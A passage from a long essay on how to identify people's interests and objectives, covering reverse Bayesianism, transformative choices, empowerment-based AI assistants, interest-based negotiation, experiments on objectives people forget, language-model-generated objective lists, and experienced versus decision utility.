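All these calculations assume that the true interest is on the list. Aethelred and his planner considered rest and purpose, but if he has an undiagnosed heart condition, his strongest interest may be in keeping his job's health insurance. The table has no column for this possibility, so the 3.0 does not include the value of discovering it.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have studied how beliefs should change when a person becomes aware of something new. In ordinary Bayesian learning, a person rules out some possibilities and divides their probability among the others in proportion. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, which they call reverse Bayesianism, a person makes room for a new possibility by reducing the probabilities of the old ones in proportion, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same. Suppose a doctor mentions the heart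 condition and Aethelred gives it a probability of 0.2. The probability of rest falls from 0.7 to 0.56 and that of purpose from 0.3 to 0.24, still in a ratio of seven to three. If, with the condition, retiring would yield −20 and working on 6, the expected benefits become 0.16 for retiring and 3.28 for working on, so the advice changes from retiring to working on.

The 0.2 has to come from the doctor, because the rule does not supply it. Keeping the old ratio is also questionable in this kind of case. Aethelred's tiredness at work may have been his reason for thinking he needed rest. Once he knows that a heart condition could explain the tiredness, he has less reason to favour rest over purpose, so the ratio should change. The rule seems safer when the new possibility does not affect the evidence for the old ones.

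A person may also have to decide how hard to look for an interest before she is aware of it. In later work, Karni and Vierø model a person who expects to discover something she cannot yet describe and has an attitude towards it. Aethelred could add a column headed "something we have not thought of" and roughly estimate its probability from experience, since experiments in decision analysis show that people often leave out objectives they later recognise as important. The benefits in that column are harder to guess. A general medical check-up is a reasonable purchase partly because it can reveal conditions that nobody thought to ask about.

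Keeping options open is another way to prepare. Dekel and colleagues report that Kreps later reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies, and Nehring (1999) likewise explains that people like flexibility because they anticipate events they cannot foresee. Someone may keep her savings within reach without being able to say what she would need them for. But this works only for people who suspect that their list is incomplete. Ahn and Sarver also describe a person who completely overlooks some of her future tastes, which then emerge when she chooses. She puts no value on options that only those tastes would make attractive, so she will give them away for nothing. Similarly, the planner who never returned to Aethelred's health would have let him give up his insurance for nothing.

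### Interests that the choice creates

Sometimes the interest does not exist yet, because the person will acquire it by choosing. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that people deciding whether to have a first child cannot know what being a parent would be like for them until they are one, and that becoming a parent may also change what they care about most. If so, they cannot fill in the table, because they do not know how good the outcome would be by their present standards, and those standards may change.

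The method of this section offers one answer to the first difficulty. A person who does not know how much she would value parenthood can assign probabilities to several possible values, as the woman at lunch does for bananas, basing them on what parents report. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has defended a similar reply. Paul objects that it is strange to make one of the most personal decisions there is from statistics about strangers, without imagining the life from the inside. That may be a real loss, but it does not show that the choice is irrational, since Lonnie would also do well to drink the clear fluids on the basis of statistics.

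The second difficulty is more serious, because *t* now depends on the act. The natural fix is to replace *p(t)* with *p(t | a)*, the probability that the person will have interest *t* after doing *a*. Suppose retired people tend to learn to value rest, so that Aethelred has a 0.9 chance of needing rest if he retires and a 0.4 chance if he keeps working. Retiring then scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 8.4, and continuing to work scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. Parfit used a similar method to compare his evening with *King Lear* to the party he missed.

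Under this formula, an act can score well by changing a person's interests instead of serving the ones she has. Bob's conversion and the piano lessons would both score well. To tell them apart, a theorist needs a view about which interests are worth acquiring, and that view cannot come from the interests themselves. An objective-list theorist already has such a view, but a desire theorist has to find some other fault with Bob's conversion, such as deception.

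Inquiry is still useful here. Aethelred cannot discover today what he will need after ten years of retirement, but he can find out how retirement has changed people like him. A trial helps less than it did with fruit, because a few weeks of leave may show him how he feels about rest now but tell him very little about the person he would gradually become. Paul suggests that people facing such choices might instead ask whether they want to discover who they would turn into. They can have that goal before they choose, but whether the discovery will be good for them is as uncertain as before.

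### Means that serve most interests

An adviser who cannot work out someone's interests may still be able to provide things that would help in most cases. Rawls used this idea to compare people's shares in a just society without judging their plans. His primary goods, which include liberties, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect, are useful for almost any plan of life. For most purposes they are means objectives, and they are attractive because *u* is positive for nearly every *t*, so the probabilities hardly matter. Money would help Aethelred whether he needed rest or purpose, and would also help with the heart condition.

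Sen replied that the same goods do different amounts for different people. Someone who cannot walk needs more money than other people to get about as well as they do. He proposed looking at capabilities, the things a person is able to do and be. Capabilities also differ from what people end up doing. A man who fasts and a man who starves eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten. Sen left open which capabilities matter most, while the philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of ten. Either way, somebody has to decide what is worth being able to do. The approach therefore needs a partial theory of what is good for people, although it needs less detail about any one person.

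AI researchers have a version that dispenses with even that. Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what happens next. Formally, it is the greatest amount of information that the agent's actions *A* can carry about the resulting state *S′*:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

If every action has a predictable result, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results it can bring about. A person who can reach eight different situations has 3 bits of empowerment, and a person who will end up in the same place whatever she does has none. An assistant can increase someone's empowerment without knowing her goals, let alone her interests.

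Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to programming assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). They trained a language model to write the predictable parts of a program and to stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a conventional assistant 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. This is encouraging for an approach that never estimates what the user wants, though the sample is small and the programmers already knew what they were trying to build. In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner found that in simulated settings with several people, an assistant that increased one person's empowerment could sharply reduce another's control and rewards. Having it maximise everyone's empowerment together reduced this problem, but the person it was meant to help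 benefited somewhat less.

More options can leave a person worse off, even one who lives alone. If Aethelred would choose correctly only 60% of the time, the freedom to decide between retiring and working on is worth 4.76 to him, less than the 5.2 he would get from being retired without a choice. The smoker is better off without the packet, and someone known to have no access to the safe is a less attractive target for robbers. Empowerment also gives equal weight to every distinguishable result, so ten more brands of cigarette count for as much as ten more places to live. A designer could weight the results by how likely they are to matter to the person, but would then have to estimate *p(t)* and *u* again.

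Darwall's depressed man shows the opposite failure. He can see his friends any evening he likes and has as many options as his neighbors, so an assistant that worked only to widen his choices could do very little for him.

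## Decision-analysis experiments on objectives people fail to list

Aethelred's table had columns for rest and purpose because he and his planner had thought of both. Somebody has to choose the columns before any calculation can start, and the obvious way is to ask the person what matters to him. Decision analysts, who do this professionally, call the things a person hopes to achieve by a decision his objectives. Some of them have measured how many objectives people forget when asked.

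### Asking why something matters

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney set out the best-known method, value-focused thinking, in a 1992 book. The person writes down everything he wants the decision to achieve, and the analyst asks why each item is important. If the answer names another objective, the first was a means objective, and the analyst asks why the new one is important. The analyst stops on reaching something that matters for its own sake, which is called a fundamental objective. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, recommend asking why each objective is important because it makes people think harder and often uncovers fundamental objectives missing from the original list.

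The planner could have asked Aethelred why he wanted to retire at 60. He could truthfully have answered that he was uneasy about his health, and if the planner had then asked why his health mattered, he would probably have had nothing to add. Those two questions would have brought them back to the subject they had dropped and led them to options that a discussion of retirement dates would not, such as seeing a doctor that month.

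Whether something is a means depends on the person. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, give the example of people who take a course only to get a pay rise, for whom knowledge is a means to that end. Other people enjoy knowing things, which makes knowledge a fundamental objective of the same decision.

Analysts care about the distinction because means objectives help people invent options but distort how they score them. Suppose a buyer rates two cars out of ten for safety and for price, then adds the scores. The first car gets 8 and 4, and the second gets 5 and 8, so the second wins by 13 to 12. If he also lists airbags, which only the first car has, and scores them 10 and 0, the first car wins by 22 to 13. But he wants airbags only because they make a car safer, so he has counted part of the safety difference twice.

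Asking why also brings out factual beliefs that others can check. Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, would say he wants milk to settle his stomach, and a pharmacist could tell him that milk will make it worse. But an analyst using this method does not question the person's final answer. Rawls's grass-counter would say he counts blades of grass because he wants to, and the analyst would record counting them as a fundamental objective.

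### Two people who want the same orange

Negotiators also settle disputes by asking people why they want something. In a story that O'Reilly's *Truth 4. Win–win, win–lose, and lose–lose negotiations* credits to the management thinker Mary Parker Follett, two sisters quarrel over an orange and cut it in half. One squeezes her half for juice and throws away the peel, while the other grates her peel for a scone and throws away the juice. McNeal, in *What Makes a Negotiation Win-Win?*, retells a version from *Getting to Yes*, Roger Fisher and William Ury's negotiation handbook, in which the children's mother asks each of them why they want the orange, then gives one all the pulp and the other all the peel.

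Fisher and Ury's approach became known as interest-based negotiation, where an "interest" is the aim behind a bargaining position. Keeney would call such an aim a more fundamental objective.

Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum (2003), in *Towards Interest-Based Negotiation*, worked out how artificial agents could negotiate this way. Most bargaining programs of the time had fixed preferences and exchanged only offers. Rahwan and colleagues gave each agent a record of why it holds a goal *g*, which they write, leaving aside the agent's social role, as

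$$(\text{SuperG},\, B,\, \text{SubG}) \rightsquigarrow g$$

SuperG contains the higher goals that *g* serves, *B* contains the beliefs that justify *g*, and SubG contains the steps needed to achieve *g*. Suppose an academic plans to go to Sydney. Her higher goal is to present a paper, her belief is that there is a conference in Sydney, and her steps are to buy a ticket and arrange somewhere to stay. Another agent can challenge any of these by reporting that the conference has moved, that she cannot afford the ticket, or that she could present the same paper more cheaply in Perth.

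The wavy arrow marks a difference from ordinary logic. Anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must accept its conclusion, but nobody has to adopt a goal because there are reasons for it. Rahwan and colleagues point out that someone who believes a red car is green is wrong, whereas someone who wants a green car can keep wanting one whatever the seller argues.

In the main example from Rahwan and colleagues, a man offers $10,000 for a station wagon and the seller refuses. She asks what he wants the wagon for and learns that he needs a big car. She tells him that modern sedans are big enough too, and he buys one for $10,000. This is a good result if she is right about sedans. They also describe an alternative in which she asks why he wants a big car, hears that he has a large family, and replies that he is young and young people don't need big cars. Here she is trying to talk him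 out of an objective that he had good reason to hold. Asking about his reasons would help her either meet his objective or argue him out of it.

*An empirical study of interest-based negotiation* (Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues, 2010) simulated negotiations between two agents. Each agent had several possible plans and needed resources that the other might own, but could misjudge the value of the other's resources by up to 70% in either direction. Every negotiation was run twice, once with offers alone and once with agents that could also ask about each other's goals and suggest cheaper ways to reach them. When both agents had goals and both could ask, the pair achieved about eight more goals per hundred negotiations than with offers alone.

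The benefit of asking depended on what the agents had got wrong. A buyer who overestimated the seller's goods made a generous first offer, which the seller accepted at once, so there was nothing to discuss. When a buyer and a seller both underestimated each other's goods, in about 13% of negotiations asking let the buyer reach a goal that it would otherwise have missed. Asking occasionally did harm, because a good suggestion could send one agent back to the start of its list of plans after the other had discarded the only plan that would have led to a deal.

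These agents told each other the truth. Pasquier and colleagues list several ways an agent could cheat, such as inventing or hiding a goal, and they could not prove that honesty was the best strategy. The programmers also gave the agents complete lists of their own goals, whereas people have to remember theirs.

### What business students left out

In 2008, Bond and colleagues thought that nobody had yet measured how well people can list their own objectives, so they devised a simple procedure to do it. Participants first write down every objective that matters to them in some decision. They then tick the objectives that matter to them on a master list of about 30, and match the items they wrote to the items they ticked. Ticked items that match something they wrote are "self-generated". The rest are "recognised", meaning that participants acknowledged them only after seeing them on the list.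 Finally, participants rank or rate the importance of the objectives.

The matching step deals with differences in wording. Someone who wrote a very general objective can match it to several items on the master list, so the researchers do not have to guess what that person meant.

Bond and colleagues first studied the choice of a business school, a decision the participants had already made. They recruited 84 MBA students from eight universities at a charity event, and 62 filled in the forms correctly. The second study covered the same decision with executive MBA students and produced 70 usable responses. The third covered a decision still in progress, following 28 first-year students who were looking for summer internships.

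| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Business school | Business school | Summer internship |
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Self-generated | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Only recognised | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Missed at least one of their own top five | 71% | 79% | No ranking |

On average, people had written down fewer than half of the objectives they later ticked. In the first study, 10% of participants had not written down the objective they later ranked first.

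Those participants ranked their objectives straight after the matching step, when they could see which ones they had missed. They might have ranked their own ideas higher to look competent, or ranked the missed ones higher because there were so many. In the second study, participants circled their ten most important objectives on the day and ranked them by email about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which were their own. This time 35% had missed their most important objective. Within the top ten, recognised objectives ranked 5.8 on average and self-generated ones 5.1, where 1 is the most important.

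Benjamin Franklin wrote in 1772 that hard decisions are hard mainly because the reasons for and against are not all present to the mind at once. Bond and colleagues therefore tested whether more time would help. They gave the internship students a week to think, encouraged them to consult other people, and sent a reminder halfway through, but the students still missed about as many objectives as the others. The students also rated the importance of every relevant objective from 1 to 9. Recognised objectives averaged 6.8 and self-generated ones 7.4.

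Bond and colleagues conclude that people omit objectives almost as important as those they list, but their figures suggest a larger difference in importance. Recognised objectives made up more than half of the ticked items in the first study. If importance had no effect on what people remembered, the average person's top five would therefore have included between two and three recognised objectives, but it included 1.4. The top ten included about four in both of the first two studies, compared with about five expected by chance. The small difference in rank in the second study is also based only on objectives that reached the top ten. People remember what matters most to them better than what matters less, but not reliably enough for an analyst to trust the first list.

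Laziness does not seem to explain the omissions. If some participants had written short lists out of laziness, they should have recognised the most new objectives. In the first study, participants with longer lists recognised slightly more, though this could easily have been chance. Participants were also too generous when matching their own objectives to the items they were shown. One student matched "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" to an item about meeting senior managers. Mistakes like this make the original lists look more complete than they were.

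The master lists, by contrast, can exaggerate how many objectives people forget, because they mix means with ends. The internship list has separate items for enhancing a résumé, becoming more attractive to employers, working at a well-known company, making useful contacts and possibly getting a permanent offer. A student who wrote only "get a good job after graduation" could tick all five as relevant, have her own objective matched to one, and appear to have forgotten the other four. Yet an analyst might say that she had named the only fundamental objective among them. Bond and colleagues deliberately did not separate means from ends, since one person's means can be another's end. Their results therefore don't show what share of *fundamental* objectives people miss.

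The results also depend on the length of the list people are shown. In a later experiment, doctoral students ticked about 22 of the 34 objectives on a list for a dissertation topic. A longer list gives people more to recognise and makes their own list look shorter by comparison. "About half" is a fair summary of these experiments, but the proportion is not a fixed property of human memory.

### Twelve executives at Seagate Software

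Bond and colleagues also describe a case outside the laboratory. In the mid-1990s, Seagate Technology, then the world's largest maker of disk drives, bought about a dozen software companies and wanted to merge them into one company. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, including the chairman and several former owners of the acquired firms. He asked what they hoped the new company would achieve, then prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders, society and their own careers. Afterwards he sent each executive a written list to correct and add to.

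Keeney combined the answers into 39 specific objectives in eight categories. The average executive had mentioned 14 of the 39, or 36%, and only one had mentioned more than half. When the group saw the full list, they agreed that it represented what the company wanted. The company then used the list to draft its vision and mission statements, according to Keeney (1999) in *Developing a Foundation for Strategy at Seagate Software*.

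These executives had more time, help and motivation than any of the students, so their short lists are strong evidence. But the 36% is not quite comparable to the students' figures, because the executives approved the combined list as a group and did not tick items one by one. For example, only one of the 12 had mentioned recognising employees' achievements. The other 11 may have forgotten it, or they may have thought it minor and seen no reason to object when it appeared on a chart with 38 other items. The objectives were also the company's, so an executive who left one out had not necessarily overlooked anything he wanted for himself.

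The case does show why it helps to ask several people separately, since the 12 together produced a list far longer than almost any of them could have written alone. Bond and colleagues advise having each group member write a list, and try to double it, before any discussion, because hearing other people's ideas can stop members from pursuing their own.

### Which prompts help

The 2010 experiments looked for ways to help one person list more objectives. Bond and colleagues first asked students to list their objectives in buying a poster, then showed them a master list and asked them to explain their omissions. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, about half said they had thought too narrowly, for instance by getting stuck on a few aspects. Another 36% said they had not thought hard enough.

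To check the first explanation, Bond and colleagues went back to the 2008 data and divided each master list into four categories. In the first study, people had listed an average of 2.60 objectives in their best category and 0.58 in their worst. If categories made no difference, the researchers would have expected 1.84 and 1.36. They concluded that people get stuck in one category and neglect others.

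This comparison is flawed because the researchers ranked the categories separately for each person by how many objectives that person had listed in them. The top category would therefore beat the average even if people remembered objectives at random. Suppose someone ticks 12 objectives, three in each of four categories, and had remembered a random six of them. On average, the fullest category would contain about 2.4 of the six and the emptiest 0.6, which is close to what the researchers found. The students' own explanations and the later experiments are better evidence about narrow thinking.

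In one experiment, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. They then saw headings such as "personal objectives after graduating" and added 4.5 more, either because of the headings or because they had a second attempt, or both. A larger experiment with 158 MBA students separated these effects by giving some students headings at the start. They listed an average of 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for students who started with a blank page, but both groups then recognised an average of 7.9 new ones on a master list. The headings seem to have made the students more specific without making their lists more complete.

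A third group in the same experiment saw four sample objectives first and later recognised an average of 10.8 that they had missed. The examples may have fixed their attention on similar ideas. Psychologists have found the same effect in memory tests, where seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. Bond and colleagues therefore advise people to write their own list before looking at anyone else's.

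In the most informative experiment, 295 MBA students listed their objectives for an internship, then tried again under one of six instructions. Their first lists had 6.4 objectives on average.

| Instruction for the second attempt | Objectives added | Participants who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Research shows that people miss many, so add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
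| The same message, and add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| The same message, and add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| The same message, and add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| The same message, with four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Asking people to check their list was the weakest of the six instructions. It produced very few additions because most people thought their list was finished. A planner who ends an interview by asking "Is there anything else?" is giving the same instruction. Telling people that their list was probably missing half their objectives produced five times as many additions. Asking for more objectives also produced more, although people told to find nine typically found about five. Headings made no reliable difference once people had been told that their list was probably incomplete.

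The students rated the added objectives about as highly as their original ones, 7.23 compared with 7.28 out of 9. Bond and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompts did not just bring out trivial objectives. They may be right, but students in five of the six groups had just read in the message that the objectives people miss are "just as important" as the ones they list, and some may have repeated this in their ratings.

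### Whether the master list puts ideas in people's heads

A sceptic could say that participants didn't have the recognised objectives until they read the list, so they hadn't forgotten them. A student who sees "gives me pride from landing a prestigious internship" may start to care about prestige at that moment, or she may tick it because it sounds sensible and ticking is easy.

Bond and colleagues reply that participants were anonymous, so they had little reason to try to impress anyone, and that people who ticked items for appearance's sake would be unlikely to rate them as important. The internship study also included two checks. One was a bogus objective, "allows me to mentor other employees", which no student had mentioned and was not on the master list. Everyone rated it along with their own objectives, and it averaged only 2.9 out of 9. The other was a reasonable objective about communication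 skills that only five students had ticked. It averaged 4.7, well below the 6.8 for recognised objectives.

These ratings show that the students were paying attention and did not approve of every objective they saw. They are weaker evidence about whether the master list led students to endorse objectives by suggestion, because the bogus objective appeared only at the rating stage, when nobody could tick it. Students were also comparing it with objectives they had endorsed a few days earlier, and people like to be consistent. A better test would be to put several plausible but unwanted objectives on the master list and count the ticks. Researchers could also ask students to list their objectives again a month later, without help, to see which recognised ones had lasted.

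The 2010 internship experiment is better evidence against the sceptic's view. Students produced about three to five further objectives before they saw any master list, so the list could not have supplied them, and most students had no category headings either. A target of nine may have pushed some students into inventing objectives, but the group without a target still added nearly three. So people do leave out objectives that they can find by themselves with more effort. Nobody has shown how many of the seven or eight objectives that people recognise on a typical master list are ones they could have found themselves, and how many are new to them.

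It is not always bad if a list creates a want. A student who had never thought about whether she would enjoy the work may be glad of the reminder, even if it changes her mind. But if the list helped shape what she wants, her later agreement is weaker evidence that the list was right. The same is true of preferences that an AI assistant helps to construct.

### From a recognised objective to an interest

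Bond and colleagues define an objective as something the decision maker wants to achieve. Their experiments therefore measure how well people can report what they want. Whether a want that people recognise is also in their interest depends on the theory of well-being.

The procedure works well for interests that people overlook, such as the commuter's interest in a light laptop, because she would tick "easy to carry" as soon as she saw it. It works less well when people lack relevant facts. Aethelred might tick "keep my health insurance" if he saw it on a list, but if he doesn't know about his heart condition, he may give the insurance little weight. The list would help him only if it led him to ask how healthy he was.

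A master list could fail in the opposite way for Darwall's depressed man. He would leave "see my friends" unticked although he knows it would be good for him, and the researchers would record it as irrelevant to him. Teresa, who gave up music to help the poor, would tick "helps other people" and rate it 9, although helping them may leave her much worse off. A researcher who took ticks to show what is good for people would be wrong about both.

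The experiments also ended before the outcomes of the decisions were known. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that missing objectives lead to worse choices. They cite Paul Nutt's earlier finding that organisations make better decisions when they consider more criteria, but we can't infer from it how these students' decisions would have turned out.

A simple scoring rule shows when an omission would matter. Suppose that a student gives each objective *i* a weight $w_i$ and each internship a score $v_i$ on that objective, then adds up the products. If internship *A* leads internship *B* by *d* points on the objectives she has listed, a forgotten objective *k* changes her choice only if

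$$w_k\,[v_k(B) - v_k(A)] > d$$

Suppose she lists pay, with a weight of 5, and learning, with a weight of 3. A bank scores 8 and 5 on these, for a total of 55, and a start-up scores 6 and 7, for a total of 51, so the bank leads by 4. But she has forgotten that she wants to be near her family, an objective with a weight of 4. If the start-up scores 6 on that and the bank 2, including it would give the start-up 16 more points than the bank, so she is about to choose the wrong internship. If both internships are in the same city, they score the same on this objective, and leaving it out doesn't affect her choice, whatever its weight.

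An importance rating of 6.8 does not measure how often the missing objectives would have changed a decision. Pay may be extremely important to a student, but it can't help her choose between offers that all pay the same. To test whether the missing objectives change decisions, researchers could randomly assign some students to use a master list before choosing, then ask all the students at the end of the summer how it had gone. Even if the list made no difference to the final choice, it might help students think of new options. For example, a student who wants to live near home might think to ask a bank for a post in her home town, even if that objective does not separate her existing offers.

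Bond and colleagues suggest some less formal aids. A person can ask friends who know her well which objectives they would expect her to have, or read a product guide such as *Consumer Reports* to see what other buyers compare. She can also try an option first, for example by renting a home before buying it. Only the trial lets her discover something that neither she nor her advisers would have thought to list. After a month in the house, she may find that she can't bear the noise.

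### Lists written by AI

Most decisions have no master list of objectives, but a language model can write one in seconds. Simon and Siebert (2025), in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, tested how good such lists are. They chose six published cases, including building evacuation, cybersecurity, self-driving cars and early drug development, in which decision analysts had worked out an organisation's or policy-maker's objectives. They described each case to GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it for a set of objectives. A simple prompt asked only for statements beginning with "maximize" or "minimize". A detailed prompt also explained Keeney's nine properties of a good set and told the model to leave out means objectives.

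Simon and Siebert scored all 12 sets from 1 to 7 on each property, first separately and then together, and had at least one author of each original case check the scores.

| Property | What it requires | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Everyone involved can tell what each objective means | 6.25 |
| Controllable | The choice can affect it | 5 |
| Measurable | There is a clear way to measure it | 5 |
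| Operational | The information needed is obtainable | 5 |
| Essential | It contains only what the choice requires | 3 |
| Nonredundant | It counts nothing twice | 3 |
| Complete | It covers everything that could affect the choice | 2.75 |
| Decomposable | Each objective can be judged separately from the others | 2.75 |
| Concise | It groups similar objectives together | 2 |

Most of the model's objectives were reasonable individually, but the sets were poor. Nearly every set had 20 items, many of which were means to other objectives. For self-driving cars, the model included minimising response time, which matters because faster responses prevent accidents, but left out speed and comfort. For evacuating buildings, it left out the risk to rescuers and the effect on friends and relatives. Keeney, who had written the original evacuation study, thought both of the model's evacuation lists were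 "better than most individuals could create" but unfit for a serious analysis.

The detailed prompt barely helped. It raised 15 of the 54 scores, mostly by half a point, and lowered six. Simon and Siebert got better results on two of the cases when they added Keeney's techniques for thinking of objectives and also told the model what was wrong with its first attempt. In the drug-development case, the score for avoiding double counting rose from 2.5 to 5 and the score for conciseness from 2 to 5. Completeness rose from 3 to 4 in the cybersecurity case but fell from 5 to 4.5 in the drug-development case. These additions made the sets of objectives much tidier but didn't reliably fill the gaps, and the criticism had to come from someone trained in decision analysis.

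Simon and Siebert ran some of the prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2 and saw broadly the same pattern, except that Gemini's sets were shorter. All the scores in the table are for GPT-4o Mini, which was a modest model in 2025 and is far behind those of late 2026. Better models tend to be better at telling means from ends and removing duplicates, so the low scores for tidiness are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The scorers also knew they were judging a machine's work, and they measured completeness against the published lists, which may have gaps.

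Simon and Siebert's advice on using these tools agrees with the earlier experiments. They recommend that people write their own objectives first, so that the model's ideas do not displace theirs, then merge the two lists, let the model improve the wording, and check the result by hand. They demonstrate this on energy policy for a defence department, combining nine human objectives, which they made up for the example, with 12 from the model and cutting the total to six. One of the final six, the safety of people who produce and transport energy, was broader in the model's version than in the human list, which included harm to personnel only in an attack.

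Simon and Siebert think that the same procedure would help individuals, even without an analyst. They did not test this, because people's preferences differ too much to provide a standard list to score against. Their cases also avoided the hardest part of Aethelred's problem. A model trained on thousands of accounts of retirement could easily suggest health insurance, a sense of purpose and time with his grandchildren, but it could not identify which of them mattered most to him unless he told it a good deal about himself.

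## Surveys and field experiments comparing choices with well-being

Even a complete list of objectives records only what someone hopes to get from a decision. To learn whether getting it is good for her, researchers need a measure of well-being that is not based on her choices. Most have asked people how they feel and compared the answers with their choices.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

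Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the same as choice utility. Experienced utility is the pleasure or pain an outcome brings, which is close to what Bentham meant. Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The toasters therefore have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

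People with normal memories can make a similar mistake. In one experiment, 32 volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds as the water gradually warmed to 15°C. When asked later which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one, as did 65% of 37 new volunteers. Across both groups, 46 of 69 people chose the longer trial, or 67%, with a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 77%.

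Kahneman and colleagues explain the result by how people remember pain. Volunteers seem to judge an episode by averaging its worst moment and its end, ignoring how long it lasted. Most of them reported that the pain eased in the last half-minute, from an average of 8.5 on a 14-point scale to 4.4. If 8.5 was the worst moment, the short trial scores 8.5 in memory and the long one (8.5 + 4.4)/2 = 6.45, so the long one seems milder. But the long trial involved more total pain. If the pain fell steadily, the extra half-minute added 30 × 6.45, or about 190 points, to the short trial's total.

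The volunteers were probably making a mistake by their own standards. Interviews found that none had wanted to endure more pain, and all of them took their hands out as soon as they could. When people compare the two pain profiles side by side, they almost always pick the shorter one. But Kahneman and colleagues call the findings illustrative because the episodes were brief and unpleasant, and people had nothing to do but wait.

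More pain can also be better for a person overall. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half. The added minute was mildly uncomfortable, but these patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant, and the researchers hoped this would make patients more willing to have another one if they needed it. If a later examination caught a cancer, the extra minute would have been very much in the patient's interest. Kahneman and colleagues accept that other things matter besides pleasure and pain, and they apply their theory only where a separate value judgement has already identified experienced utility as the right measure.

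Within those cases, they define the total utility of an episode as the sum of its moments:

$$U = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt$$

Here *u(t)* is how good or bad the person feels at time *t*, and *T* is how long the episode lasts. The formula assumes that what comes before or after a stretch of time does not affect its value (separability), and that the order of the moments makes no difference (time neutrality). Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, sees philosophical problems with both. If two people have the same good and bad years, one in rising order and the other in falling order, the formula scores their lives equally, though many people would rather have the first. In reply to a related worry, Kahneman and colleagues say that present feelings already include the effects of the past, as when a long walk is less pleasant after a morning of tennis. Their reply does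 not explain why anyone should care about the order of the years.

### Wanting without liking

The volunteers chose badly because their memories were inaccurate. People can also pursue something that they don't expect to enjoy. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge recalls that until the late 1980s, he and most of his colleagues thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of a reward. His experiments on rats changed his mind.

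Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, which gives researchers a measure of liking that doesn't depend on choice. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain regions. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, but they licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without any sign that they liked it more. People with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about them.

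Robinson and Berridge think this explains why the urge to take a drug can grow even if the pleasure fades and the person sincerely wants to quit. In vulnerable people, they argue, repeated use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to reminders of the drug, and the change can last for years. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose or another for salt water. They said that both buttons delivered a placebo and often insisted that they had pressed them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. They behaved rather like Quinn's imaginary man who turns on every radio he sees. An economist observing their choices would assign the weak dose a positive choice utility, although the users felt nothing.

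*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents a theory by Edmund Rolls that separates wanting from liking less sharply. On this theory, the same specification of a reward produces both the motivation to seek it and the emotion felt on getting it. This would be efficient, because genes would need to specify each goal only once, and it fits the fact that people usually like what they want. Rolls regards Berridge's "wanting" as a learned approach to cues, which contributes to addiction. If he is right, the separation may matter much less in everyday choices. Even on Berridge's account, the experiments show only that wanting and liking can separate, and they don't measure how often this happens when someone chooses a job.

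### Choosing the less happy option

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked respondents which of two options they would choose and which would give them greater well-being. One scenario offers two jobs that are almost identical except for their pay, hours and time for sleep. The first pays $80,000 a year, with reasonable hours and about seven and a half hours of sleep a night. The second pays $140,000, but has unusual hours and leaves less time for sleep.

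The two answers usually agreed, but the exceptions followed a pattern and were not just careless answers. Among people who expected the same well-being from an option, those who expected it to bring more purpose, control over their lives, family happiness or social status were more likely to choose it.

Because each respondent made both judgements at the same time, poor forecasting cannot explain why the two differed. Someone who picks the $140,000 job while predicting that the other job would make her happier may be wrong about her future feelings, but she is choosing against her own prediction. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that such choices are not mistakes at all. That seems right for a parent who takes the money for her children's sake, but it is less clear for someone who takes it to impress an old rival and would be embarrassed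 to admit it. Even when a respondent's two answers agree, the choice may not make her happier, since her prediction may be wrong.

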